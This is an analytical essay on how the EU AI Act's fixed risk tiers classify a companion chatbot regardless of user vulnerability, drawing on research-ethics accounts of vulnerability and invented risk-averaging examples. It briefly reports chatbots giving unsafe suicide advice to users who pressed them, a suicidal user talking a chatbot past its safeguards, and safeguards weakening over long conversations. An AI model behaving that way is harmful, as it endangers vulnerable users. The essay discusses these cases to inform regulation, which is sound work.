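# Fixed risk tiers in AI regulation and harms that depend on who the user is

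## How risk tiers assign duties to AI systems

Risk-based regulation makes the law stricter where the danger is greater. For artificial intelligence, a legislature usually defines a few risk tiers and sorts AI systems into them by purpose. Each tier fixes the legal duties owed for every system in it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024, is the best-known law of this kind. Some harms fit this scheme badly because they depend less on a system's purpose than on the person using it.

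A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use for continuing emotional or social interaction. Its users might include a contented adult who chats with it on the train home, a recently widowed woman who talks to it most of the night, and a 14-year-old who tells it things he tells nobody else. The provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, gives all three the same software for the same stated purpose of companionship. This raises the question of which risk tier the system belongs in.

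### Risk, and why the law sorts in advance

Among the Act's definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, risk is the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

risk = probability × severity

Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100 and a risk's score is its severity multiplied by its probability. A harm of severity 100 that affects one user in 10,000 scores 0.01, and so does an annoyance of severity 0.1 that affects one user in ten. Few regulators would treat the two alike, and the Act doesn't force them to, because it requires only a "combination" of severity and probability. Some harms can't be scored this way at all. The research project *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act* starts from the difficulty that the word "risk" suggests a number,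 while the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which require qualitative judgement.

For the chatbot, both factors may differ between the commuter, the widow and the boy, but a legislator writing a tier has to choose one answer for all three. In *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025), the legal scholar Gil Gasiola calls this an abstract risk assessment. It deals with the general aspects of a type of system and cannot account for the features of one product or the setting where someone uses it. A concrete assessment can, and the firm that makes the product usually carries it out.

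The AI Act uses broad risk tiers partly because it covers such different systems. Its definition of an AI system includes both email spam filters and software that helps judges interpret the law, and the Commission argued when it proposed the Act that identical duties for everything would be disproportionate. Laws also have to treat like cases alike, which pushes legislators towards general categories. Finally, a firm needs to know its duties before it sells anything. Gil Gasiola points out that a firm that cannot tell which tier applies must either follow the stricter rules to be safe or risk a fine.

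Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the EU AI Act product safety legislation at heart. Product safety law makes the manufacturer deal with the danger before the first sale, and *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* traces the Act's advance controls to the principles of precaution and proportionality. By contrast, a court hearing a claim for damages can look closely at who was hurt and why, but only after the injury and for one claimant at a time.

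### Four categories and two routes to high risk

The Act's strictest category is the prohibited practices in Article 5. They include predicting crimes solely by profiling people and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring emotions at work or in school. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability in a way that causes significant harm. The list is exhaustive, and adding or removing a practice requires the full legislative procedure.

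Providers may put a high-risk AI system on the market only if they run a risk management system, use training data that meets quality criteria, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and show that the AI system is accurate and robust. They must then monitor it and report serious incidents. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route somewhat. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and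 safety. The EU also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules instead.

The use-case route, in Article 6(2), relies on a list in Annex III. A use case is a purpose in a setting, such as screening job applicants. Annex III names eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice, and lists the high-risk uses in each. Under education, for example, it lists software that decides who gets into a university.

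Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. The provider must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database. This is the only point in the high-risk rules where assessing a specific system can change its tier, and the assessment can only lower it. Gil Gasiola finds no procedure for moving a system outside Annexes I and III to a higher tier if it turns out to be dangerous in a particular use, and he calls the omission a significant loophole.

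Article 50 sets out the transparency duties. Providers must make sure that people who interact directly with their systems know they are dealing with a machine. They must also mark any text, images, audio or video their systems generate as artificial.

AI systems that match none of the descriptions above are minimal or no risk, a category the Act neither names nor gives a test for. Providers face no mandatory requirements specific to this tier, though the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Most AI systems probably belong here. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots, spam filters and computer games as examples of AI without particular risks.

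### What the provider says the system is for

Both routes to high-risk classification depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states in its instructions, documentation and marketing. The provider classifies its own system, and national market surveillance authorities check the result. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the rules. They are not binding, and the Commission took comments on them until 23 July 2026.

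Under the Commission's interpretation, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes them. The Commission also treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as suitable for almost anything without consistently ruling those uses out. A general-purpose chatbot could therefore fall into the high-risk tier because an employer might use it to rank job applicants. Its conversations with a lonely teenager would not affect its classification.

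The legal definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", so a provider can specify the intended users. If the companion chatbot's instructions say that it is for adults, the 14-year-old's use falls outside the intended purpose and becomes what the Act calls reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to anticipate such misuse and guard against it, but it places no comparable duty on providers of minimal-risk systems.

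Legislators can regulate an AI system based on what it can readily do, whatever its stated purpose. The July 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans cover systems built for that purpose. They also cover any system from which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not put adequate safeguards in place.

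A system's purpose is also hard to identify in practice. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 practitioners at one large industrial company classify AI systems with a web tool that turned the Act's rules into questions. They watched 11 of them at work and logged the other 67. People answered more confidently when their system had a clear purpose, and struggled when it did many things or was still in development. Several of the 11 wrongly answered questions about prohibited practices because they considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of what it was for. Of the 67, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, most often the one about Annex I product laws. The study measured confidence and use of the help pages more than correctness, and one company's staff are a narrow sample. Still, a chatbot that people use for homework, recipes and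 grief is the kind of multipurpose system these practitioners struggled with.

### Why the pyramid misleads

The Commission explains the Act with a pyramid that has unacceptable risk at the top, followed by high risk, limited risk and, at the base, minimal risk. The idea may come from the German Data Ethics Commission, which proposed a five-level pyramid in 2019, graded by the likelihood and severity of harm. The Act does not place every system on exactly one level, although the pyramid suggests that it does.

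The "limited risk" level causes most of the confusion because it refers to transparency duties that apply to any system meeting the conditions in Article 50, whatever its tier. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is subject to the high-risk duties and must also disclose that it is a machine. Schnitzer and colleagues had to build their tool so that one system could be classified as both high-risk and limited-risk. The rules on emotion recognition overlap further, since Article 5 bans it in workplaces and schools, Annex III lists it as high-risk, and Article 50 imposes a transparency duty.

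Gil Gasiola also argues that the AI Act's risk pyramid is missing a level. Providers must still document and register systems that Article 6(3) exempts from the high-risk tier, so these systems are neither high-risk nor minimal-risk. He would replace the pyramid with a series of yes-or-no questions, with the transparency duties applying in parallel.

An ordinary text-based companion chatbot is minimal-risk under the Act, with a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Ordinary companionship is not a prohibited practice and does not appear in Annex III. The chatbot is not a product that needs outside assessment, although it might become one if its provider sold it as a treatment for depression, since medical device law could then apply. A version that read the user's mood from her face or voice could count as emotion recognition and so as high-risk, but the Act defines emotion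 recognition by its use of biometric data, which excludes a system that infers grief from typed words. Unless the provider has done something that falls under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, the classification does not depend on who the user is, and it is the same for the commuter, the widow and the boy.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties are not yet in application. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, gives these dates:

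| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; the new bans on sexual imagery apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged; generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output |
| High-risk duties, Annex III use cases | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
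| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The legislators gave three reasons for the delay: technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and going ahead regardless would have raised compliance costs.

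The duties also do not apply to a high-risk system that its provider lawfully placed on the market before the relevant date, unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A mood-reading companion launched in the summer of 2027 could therefore remain exempt until its design changed significantly, though few AI products go unchanged for long.

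Medical device regulators have sorted products into tiers for much longer than AI regulators have. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sorts devices into three classes by how much control is needed for reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls, which include registration and rules on manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements specific to the device type, such as labelling or testing. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness to the Food and Drug Administration before selling the device.

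## What makes a user vulnerable

User vulnerability is a condition or circumstance that makes a given use more likely to harm a person, or makes the harm more severe. It is the reason a companion chatbot may be more dangerous for the widow or the 14-year-old boy than for the commuter. When the difference between users is large, the harm is user-dependent.

In this sense, a person is vulnerable to particular agents and particular threats, as the philosopher Robert Goodin held in work discussed in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012). Grief may expose the widow to harm from a companion chatbot she talks to most of the night, but it doesn't change her risk from a spam filter.

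Much of the thinking about who counts as vulnerable comes from bioethics. Before a medical study recruits anyone, an ethics board has to decide which participants will need extra protection. A regulator who classifies a chatbot before launch has much the same problem, because the chatbot has no users yet.

### Lists, a shared condition, and layers

The traditional approach is to list vulnerable groups. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles for American research, named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. The 1991 US federal rule, which Iltis (2009) quotes in *Vulnerability in Biomedical Research*, gave as examples children, prisoners, pregnant women, mentally disabled people, and people with little money or education. Under this approach, a person is vulnerable if she belongs to a listed group, and a review board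 can often check membership from a form.

The lists rarely come with a full explanation. Rogers and colleagues find at least three reasons behind the Belmont groups: some people cannot give proper consent, some are easier to coerce or exploit, and some face greater harm, for instance because they are already ill. The Belmont Report does not explain how these reasons relate to one another. *The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics* (Bracken-Roche, Bell and colleagues, 2017) compared 11 national and international research policies and found that only three defined vulnerability or vulnerable subjects. Without a definition, a board has little guidance when someone outside the listed groups seems to need protection.

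In *The Vulnerable Subject*, the legal theorist Martha Fineman (2008) calls vulnerability "universal and constant, inherent in the human condition". People have bodies that fail, and they depend on others for long stretches of their lives. She therefore looks at the institutions that a society sets up to manage vulnerability. A regulator who followed her would focus less on which chatbot users are weak and more on how the provider treats anyone who comes to depend on its product.

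The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna objects to universal accounts of this kind in *Vulnerabilidad* (2011). If middle-class Swedes are as vulnerable as the indigenous people of Latin America, she argues, a study needs the same safeguards for both, and the people who need more get nothing extra. This is not quite fair to Fineman, who accepts in *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017) that the shared condition shows itself differently in individuals and often leaves them in very different positions. But this does not settle how much more protection the boy needs than the commuter.

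In a 2009 paper subtitled "Layers not labels", Luna proposes that vulnerability comes in layers. In her example, a woman living in a country that does not respect reproductive rights has one layer. With money and an education, she can avoid some of the consequences. If she is poor, she has another layer, since she may be unable to get emergency contraception, and illiteracy or a lack of identity papers would add more. She can also lose one layer and keep the rest, for example by learning to read.

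Luna (2019), in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, adds that a layer is a disposition that causes harm only under some stimulus condition, just as a fragile glass breaks only when dropped. She also describes cascades, in which one layer sets off or worsens others. *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities*, a study with Kenyan adolescents who have lived with HIV since around birth, explains that researchers using her method rate each layer by its seriousness and its probability. The AI Act defines risk by the same two quantities, but applies them to types of system rather than to a person's circumstances.

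Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, needs and feelings, and it varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. After a flood, an insured family in a rich country may spend a few weeks in emergency housing, while a poor family without help may never recover. The boy's age is an inherent source and the widow's bereavement is a situational one, although the categories overlap. Either kind can be dispositional, meaning only potential, or occurrent, meaning present now. Everybody is dispositionally vulnerable to hunger, but someone with a full larder is not occurrently vulnerable to it.

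They call vulnerability pathogenic when it comes from abusive or oppressive relationships, or from help that backfires. For example, a carer may abuse a disabled person who depends on their care. Their example of help that backfired is the Northern Territory Emergency Response. The Australian government intervened in the name of protecting Aboriginal children from sexual abuse, but they think the intervention made the communities more vulnerable. They want protection to preserve people's control over their own lives wherever possible.

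Luna doubts that taxonomies help in practice. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, an article about excluding psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, warns that a board may tick off the categories and miss how one source of vulnerability affects another. The distinction between potential and present vulnerability holds up reasonably well against this objection, since Luna's stimulus conditions serve nearly the same purpose.

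### Too many people and too few

In 2004 Carol Levine and colleagues criticized the lists of vulnerable groups used in research ethics as both too broad and too narrow. As Rogers and colleagues explain the argument, the lists were too broad because guidelines kept adding groups until almost everyone counted as vulnerable and "special" protection no longer meant much. Listing groups also encouraged boards to treat all their members as unable to look after themselves. The lists were too narrow because they concentrated on whether people could consent, and so overlooked dangerous study designs, researchers with conflicts of interest and badly run institutions, all of which can endanger a competent adult.

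A list of vulnerable groups can miss people who look quite secure. In *Not the usual suspects*, Luna and Vanderpoel (2013) consider middle-class pregnant women who are sold private storage of their babies' umbilical cord blood. They argue that an approach based on categories cannot explain how these women are vulnerable, whereas a layered approach can identify several ways.

Excluding people to protect them can also harm them. Review boards have kept children, pregnant women, old people and people with mental illnesses out of research, so doctors know less about how to treat them. Members of a group listed as vulnerable may also have different vulnerabilities, or none. *Shared decision making in mental health* makes this point about psychiatric patients. A law that barred everyone with a history of depression from using companion chatbots would similarly harm any of them who benefit from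 the conversations.

A risk tier based on such a list would rate a use too high for listed people it does not endanger and too low for unlisted people it does. In an interview for *Group questions value of vulnerability designation*, Levine still supported protections for children and asked for clearer rules on research with mentally ill people. But she also wanted boards to ask what about each study might make particular people vulnerable.

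### Vulnerability that begins with use

A list of vulnerabilities works only for those that exist before the person opens the app. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) use the term "emergent vulnerability" for the kind that arises through continued interaction with a chatbot. They observe that existing law protects people by group, capacity or context. For example, it protects children because they are immature and shoppers because they are buying something. In each case the lawmaker has to know about the vulnerability in advance.

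A user might become vulnerable through using a companion chatbot. The chatbot is available at any hour, is consistently patient and remembers what the user told it last month. It may agree with nearly everything the user says, with nobody else there to disagree. Some users start looking after the chatbot's supposed needs and neglect their own. By then the company can also hurt them by raising the price, changing the chatbot's personality or closing it down. Safeguards may weaken over the same period. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its own could become less reliable in long conversations.

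This is an argument about mechanisms, and Teo and colleagues call for long-term studies to test it. They do cite MIT research on an online community of people with AI companions, which found that attachments formed over time among people who had not been looking for a companion. But people who join such a community are already attached, so the finding can't show how often ordinary use leads to attachment.

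The provider of a companion chatbot can expect some users to become dependent but cannot identify them at launch, just as a brewer knows that some customers will become alcoholics without knowing which ones. The claim that nobody can list emergent vulnerability in advance therefore also needs qualifying.

The provider may owe these users more because its product helped make them dependent, but this is disputed. Goodin thought the history of a relationship was irrelevant, and that what matters is how far one person's interests depend on another and what the other can do to help. The philosopher Eva Kittay disagreed, and Rogers and colleagues side with her, because how someone became dependent affects who should respond and how. On Kittay's view, a firm that designed its chatbot to keep lonely people talking owes them more than another firm owes users who became attached to its recipe assistant.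 The firm cannot meet this obligation simply by switching the chatbot off. Teo and colleagues report that users have been distressed and disoriented when companies withdrew features without warning, and a safety measure that did the same could create pathogenic vulnerability.

### What user vulnerability is not

Deliberate misuse depends on what the user is trying to do. A fraudster who has a chatbot write letters to pensioners endangers them and need not be vulnerable himself. But some people who misuse chatbots are vulnerable. Chatbots have given unsafe advice about suicide to people who kept pressing for it, and a suicidal man who talks a chatbot past its safeguards is in grave danger from it. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" makes the distinction harder to draw, because it also covers innocent use, such as a 14-year-old using a chatbot meant for adults.

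A user's vulnerability is separate from the sensitivity of the topic. A pharmacology student can safely ask which doses are lethal, while seemingly harmless low-calorie recipes may harm someone with anorexia. A filter based on topic would block the student's question and allow the recipes.

Most of the high-risk uses in Annex III concern harm to people about whom a system helps make decisions. A rejected job applicant may be vulnerable because she is young, ill or poor, but the user is the recruiter, and the applicant may never see the software. The law may have good reason to protect her, though protecting people from harm caused by their own conversations with a chatbot is a different problem.

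Lower accuracy for some groups is also different from user-dependent harm. Speech recognition that mishears people with strong accents gives them worse output, and better training data may fix that. User-dependent harm can occur even when everyone gets the same output. The advice "trust your instincts" is harmless for the commuter, but it may be ruinous for someone who has a sudden urge that week to sell their house.

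### Three hard cases

If the list of vulnerable users includes everyone under 18, a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot for help with quadratic equations is vulnerable, and any extra duties apply to that help. This is over-classification, at least for this conversation. Fineman's account puts him in the same condition as everyone else. The layered account fits better because it counts his age as a layer of vulnerability but recognizes that algebra does not trigger the harms that make his age matter. That could change within a few messages if he mentions that he is failing at school and can't face his parents. A provider that cannot reliably notice the change has some reason to prefer the cruder rule based on age.

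An adult in the first week of a manic episode is a harder case. She sleeps three hours a night, feels better than she has in years and wants the chatbot's help with a plan to leave her job and borrow money for a business. A list of diagnoses would miss her if she has never been diagnosed, and if she has, it would also cover her during the years when she is well. Luna's account describes the danger more precisely, since it treats the illness as a layer, an agreeable chatbot as a possible stimulus condition, and the harms as ones that can cascade when lost sleep worsens the mania and the mania leads her into debt. But somebody has to notice that she is ill, and she may be the last to do so, which means that asking users whether they feel vulnerable would not identify her.

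A user can also become vulnerable gradually, by growing dependent on a chatbot. Suppose a man signs up in January as a healthy adult with a new job in a strange city, and by June he talks to the chatbot for five hours a day and has stopped answering his sister's calls. No list of vulnerable groups would have included him in January. Fineman's account covers him throughout, but it doesn't distinguish June from January unless somebody looks at how his situation has changed. A layered assessment would find the new layer of vulnerability if somebody repeated it. There may be no particular day on which he became vulnerable, and Teo and colleagues point out that the law handles a single harmful event with a traceable cause better than harm that accumulates slowly.

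### What a regulator can apply before sale

Of the three accounts, only the list lets a regulator set different duties toward different users before the product has any users. A legislature can write an age or a diagnosis into a statute, and a provider can learn its duties from the text. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities takes this form, referring to age, disability and social or economic situation.

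A regulator can also apply Fineman's account before a product goes on sale, because it can impose the same minimum protection on every provider without knowing anything about the users. But the minimum is hard to set, because the commuter has to put up with whatever protection the boy needs, and lowering it to suit the commuter may leave the boy exposed.

Luna's layers are the hardest to apply in advance. Lange, Rogers and Dodds, in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, describe her view as making vulnerability irreducibly contextual. An ethics board can study the context of one research project, but a chatbot may have millions of users in millions of contexts. Even with a board's approval, some vulnerability can go unnoticed. *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities* reports that some sources of vulnerability in the Kenyan research became clear only after the project had been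 approved and the work had begun. A regulator could still use part of the method by requiring providers to describe, before launch, the conditions under which they expect harm, such as sleeplessness or a recent death in the family. Those conditions could be matched to actual people only once people were using the product.

A regulator who relies on a list therefore misses most of the vulnerability that Luna's account covers. A list treats the 15-year-old the same way whether he is doing algebra or in despair, and it leaves out the manic woman unless she already has a diagnosis. By June, it still does not include the man who signed up in January.

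## When a fixed tier counts as a misclassification

Under the AI Act, an ordinary companion chatbot carries transparency duties but is not high-risk, whether its user is the commuter, the widow or the 14-year-old boy. Anyone who thinks this classification is wrong for the boy has to establish four premises:

1. The law assigns tiers by purpose, so a system keeps its tier whoever uses it.
2. People who use the system for the same purpose face different risks from it.
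3. The difference crosses the line between tiers. At least one subgroup, meaning people who share a trait relevant to risk, such as an age band or a diagnosis, faces a risk that belongs in another tier.
4. No other legal duty makes up the difference for that subgroup.

If all four are true, the tier misclassifies the use for that subgroup. Under-classification places a use in a lower tier than its risk to the subgroup warrants, and over-classification places it in a higher one. Either can happen even when the provider applies every rule correctly. By contrast, the practitioners whom Schnitzer and colleagues watched sometimes misapplied the Act's rules, and better instructions might have helped them.

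### What would refute the premises

The argument holds only if a user's vulnerability cannot change a system's tier. For the use cases in Annex III, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". A system whose intended purpose includes none of those uses therefore cannot be high-risk under Annex III, no matter how badly it affects some users.

The exemption in Article 6(3) also depends on the system's task. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can use it if the system meets one of four conditions, even though some risks may remain, and need not separately check whether the system is dangerous. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the same provision as requiring a concrete assessment of risk, with the conditions as signs that the risk is low. On that reading, a user's circumstances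 might count, but only as a reason to keep a system in the high-risk tier where Annex III already places it. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is a real exception, because a provider must estimate how likely significant harm is in order to apply it.

Data showing that all subgroups fare about equally would refute the claim that risk varies between users, as would evidence that the variation comes from differences in purpose. Suppose the boy comes to harm because he uses his companion as a therapist, and adults who do the same come to harm just as often. The law would then need a better list of purposes, and a tier for chatbots that people use as therapists would protect him. But a legislator can't fix the scheme by adding a purpose called "companionship for 14-year-olds", because that is a rule about users.

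A subgroup may face a much higher risk than other users and still fall below the threshold for a higher tier. If a music recommender seriously harms one user in ten million each year, a subgroup with a hundred times that risk still faces only a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm each year.

Consumer protection, product safety and data protection law also apply alongside the Act. If one of these obliged the provider to protect the boy as well as the high-risk duties would, the system's tier would make no practical difference. Similarly, over-classification matters less if the law relaxes the high-risk duties when a system turns out to be harmless to most people. The law does this to some extent, since Article 8, as Gasiola and colleagues note, adjusts the requirements to the system's purpose and the concrete risks it poses.

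### How an average can miss a small group

A regulator who wants a single figure for a system can average the risk over all its users:

R = Σ p_g h_g

Here p_g is a subgroup's share of the users and h_g is the yearly chance that a given member suffers serious harm. The regulator multiplies the two for each subgroup and adds up the results.

Take an invented companion chatbot with 1,000,000 users. Two per cent of them, or 20,000 people, are vulnerable in a way that matters for this use, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of serious harm in a year. The other 980,000 have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Suppose the law treats a system as high-risk when the chance exceeds 1 in 1,000. Then:

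R = (0.02 × 0.005) + (0.98 × 0.00001) = 0.0001098

About 110 people suffer serious harm over the year, and 100 of them belong to the vulnerable 2%. The average risk is 1.1 in 10,000, roughly a ninth of the high-risk line. The chatbot therefore stays in the lower tier, even though the risk to a vulnerable user is five times the line.

Now suppose the chatbot catches on among vulnerable people, and their share rises to 20%:

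| | 2% vulnerable | 20% vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to a vulnerable user | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Risk to any other user | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| People seriously harmed in a year | about 110 | about 1,008 |
| Average risk | 1.1 in 10,000 | 10.1 in 10,000 |
| Tier | Lower | High-risk |

The average crosses the threshold when about 19.8% of users are vulnerable. The chatbot's function, instructions and advertising have not changed, and no individual user is in more danger than before.

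The average can also fall while the number of people harmed rises. If the provider of the second chatbot signs up another 100,000 low-risk users, one more person a year comes to harm, but the average drops to 9.2 in 10,000 and the chatbot returns to the lower tier. Gasiola and colleagues call it "risk hacking" when providers choose whichever interpretation of risk suits them. In one of their examples, a provider treats any harm it has not yet observed as having zero probability, which gives it a reason to collect as little data as possible.

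Much also depends on whether the regulator measures risk per conversation, per user or across all users. If a vulnerable user has 1,000 conversations a year with the invented chatbot, her risk in each is about 1 in 200,000, which sounds negligible. Over the year it is 1 in 200. The chance that at least one of the million users comes to serious harm that year is practically 100%. A provider who wanted a low tier would quote the risk per conversation.

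Multiplying probability by severity can also make a rare catastrophe look minor. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach, in which the regulator considers how bad a harm would be before how likely it is. This helps with rare catastrophes but not with the vulnerable 2%. Every harm in the invented case is equally serious, so the regulator still has to decide whose probability to measure.

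Averages mislead in real populations too. *Use of large-scale HRQoL datasets to generate individualised predictions* sorted hip replacement patients into 55 groups by how surgery was likely to affect their quality of life. The average patient had an 81% chance of a noticeable improvement. Only two groups, with about 12,000 patients in total, had a chance within 5% of that figure. About 53,000 patients were in groups with a chance below 70%.

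### The cost of moving everyone up

Suppose the legislature moves the original chatbot, with its 2% of vulnerable users, into the high-risk tier. The other 98% are now over-classified. If the new duties halve everyone's risk, they prevent about 50 serious harms a year among the vulnerable users and about five among the rest. If the duties also cost €1 per user, each harm prevented costs about €400 among the vulnerable users and about €200,000 among the rest.

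Over-classification does most of its damage through safeguards that change the product for people who don't need them. The commuter notices if the provider, having assessed the risks, makes the chatbot check his age or refuse to discuss a bad day at work. He never sees the technical documentation, which costs about the same to write for a thousand users as for a million.

Protection can even leave most people worse off. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (Kent, Rothwell and colleagues, 2010) describes a hypothetical treatment that cuts the risk of a bad outcome by a quarter but causes two serious adverse events per 1,000 patients each year. Counting those events, treatment lowers the five-year risk from 30% to 23.5% for a quarter of the patients and raises it from 2% to 2.5% for the rest. The overall rate falls from 9% to 7.75%, so the trial looks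 like a success even though the treatment does three-quarters of its patients more harm than good.

Kent and colleagues report that in large trials the riskiest quarter of patients often has 5 to 20 times as many bad outcomes as the safest quarter. In the main trial of drotrecogin alfa, which they cite as an example, the severe sepsis drug reduced deaths overall, but only the half of patients who were most likely to die benefited. The other half risked bleeding with no gain in survival. A chatbot safeguard might have a similar effect if a companion chatbot kept referring a lonely adult to a crisis line and she stopped using it, even though it had been doing her good.

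In the invented case, the lower tier is wrong for the 2% and the higher tier is wrong for the 98%.

### When fixed tiers work well

Fixed tiers make few errors when risk varies more between purposes than within them. Variance, a standard measure of spread, splits into these two parts:

total variance = variance between purposes + average variance within purposes

The variance between purposes measures how far each purpose's average risk lies from the overall average, and the variance within a purpose measures how much risk differs among its users. When the variance between purposes is much larger, the purpose alone gives a good estimate of most people's risk.

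Software that decides university admissions can seriously harm almost any applicant, while a spam filter can do little harm to almost anyone, so a legislator can safely put them in different tiers without knowing who the applicants or email users are. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which explains how Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, decides which risks are tolerable, gives comparable figures for industries. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 388,565 in services. This thirtyfold gap is a good reason for a regulator to treat the industries differently, although an industry average still groups tractor drivers with farm bookkeepers.

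Variance is only a rough guide, because users can differ enormously and still all belong in the same tier. The number of people in the wrong tier can also mislead. In the invented case, the lower tier is right for 98% of users, but the other 2% suffer 91% of the serious harm.

### Whether the Act's tiers are averages at all

Nobody calculated R for companion chatbots before the EU left them out of Annex III, so a defender of the Act can object that the averaging argument has no calculation to refute. Gasiola and colleagues support part of this objection. They trace the tiers to an abstract assessment by the legislator and find no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's original impact assessment or its recent guidelines.

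On their account, the legislator classifies a system by first weighing its possible harm against its purpose, and then asking whether the benefits of regulating it outweigh the burden on firms and authorities. This explains why Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical reasons, where the intrusion is just as great but the purpose is better. The Act also sets no threshold for a subgroup to cross, at 1 in 1,000 or any other number.

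The objection is right about the method. The worked case cannot show that the legislators miscalculated, and it would not persuade a court that a provider had chosen the wrong tier. But an abstract judgement about companion chatbots still has to assume something about the people who use them. Legislators who picture the commuter overlook the boy, as they would if they relied on the average, and they have no figures from which they might notice the mistake. If they picture the boy, they put the commuter's use in too high a tier.

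A regulator can also compare risks without putting numbers on them. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add a use case within Annex III's eight areas only if its risk is at least as great as that of the systems already listed. This requires ranking risks, which Gasiola and colleagues think is possible even for harms to rights that have no price, since courts make such rankings whenever they decide that one right outweighs another. A regulator can therefore ask whether a companion chatbot is at least as dangerous to the boy as recruitment software is to a job applicant. Comparing self-harm with a lost job is difficult, but Article 7 already requires such comparisons.

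A better defense of the lower tier is that legislators may have known about the vulnerable 2% and decided that protecting them did not justify burdening everyone else. In that case they chose to accept some harm, and a critic who calls the tier a misclassification is disagreeing with how they weighed that harm against the burden. This defense is strongest if the same duties must apply to all users. If a duty could apply mainly to the people in danger, most of the burden on the others would disappear, and the legislators would have to weigh the matter again.

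### One person's risk or everyone's harm

In the four-premise argument, the right tier depends on a vulnerable person's individual chance of harm, however few such people there are. A regulator could instead count the total number of people harmed, which can reverse the ranking of two products. For example, an app with 1,000 users who each have a 1 in 200 chance of serious harm in a year would harm about five people, while a chatbot with 500 million users who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance would harm about 5,000. Only the app's individual risk is above the invented line of 1 in 1,000, even though the chatbot would harm a thousand times as many people.

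Someone who cares only about the total would ask whether 110 serious harms a year are too many for the benefits the chatbot brings. She would not say that the vulnerable 2% are under-classified, but she would still want to know that 100 of the harms fall on them, because protecting them prevents the most harm.

The criteria in Article 7 include both measures. The Commission must consider whether a harm could affect many people or could disproportionately affect a particular group, and the text does not rank the two. HSE combines them more explicitly. It sets an upper limit on the risk to any individual and generally rules out activities that exceed it, whatever their benefits. Below the limit, it weighs the cost of further precautions against the harm they would prevent. For death, the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed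 on them. HSE treats these figures as guidelines, and they do not transfer directly to chatbots, because not all serious harms from chatbots are fatal and most users choose to use them.

HSE sees faults in relying on either measure alone. Weighing costs against benefits sets no limit on what one person may have to bear. A fixed limit can lead regulators to assume unrealistic worst cases and so require precautions that cost far more than they are worth.

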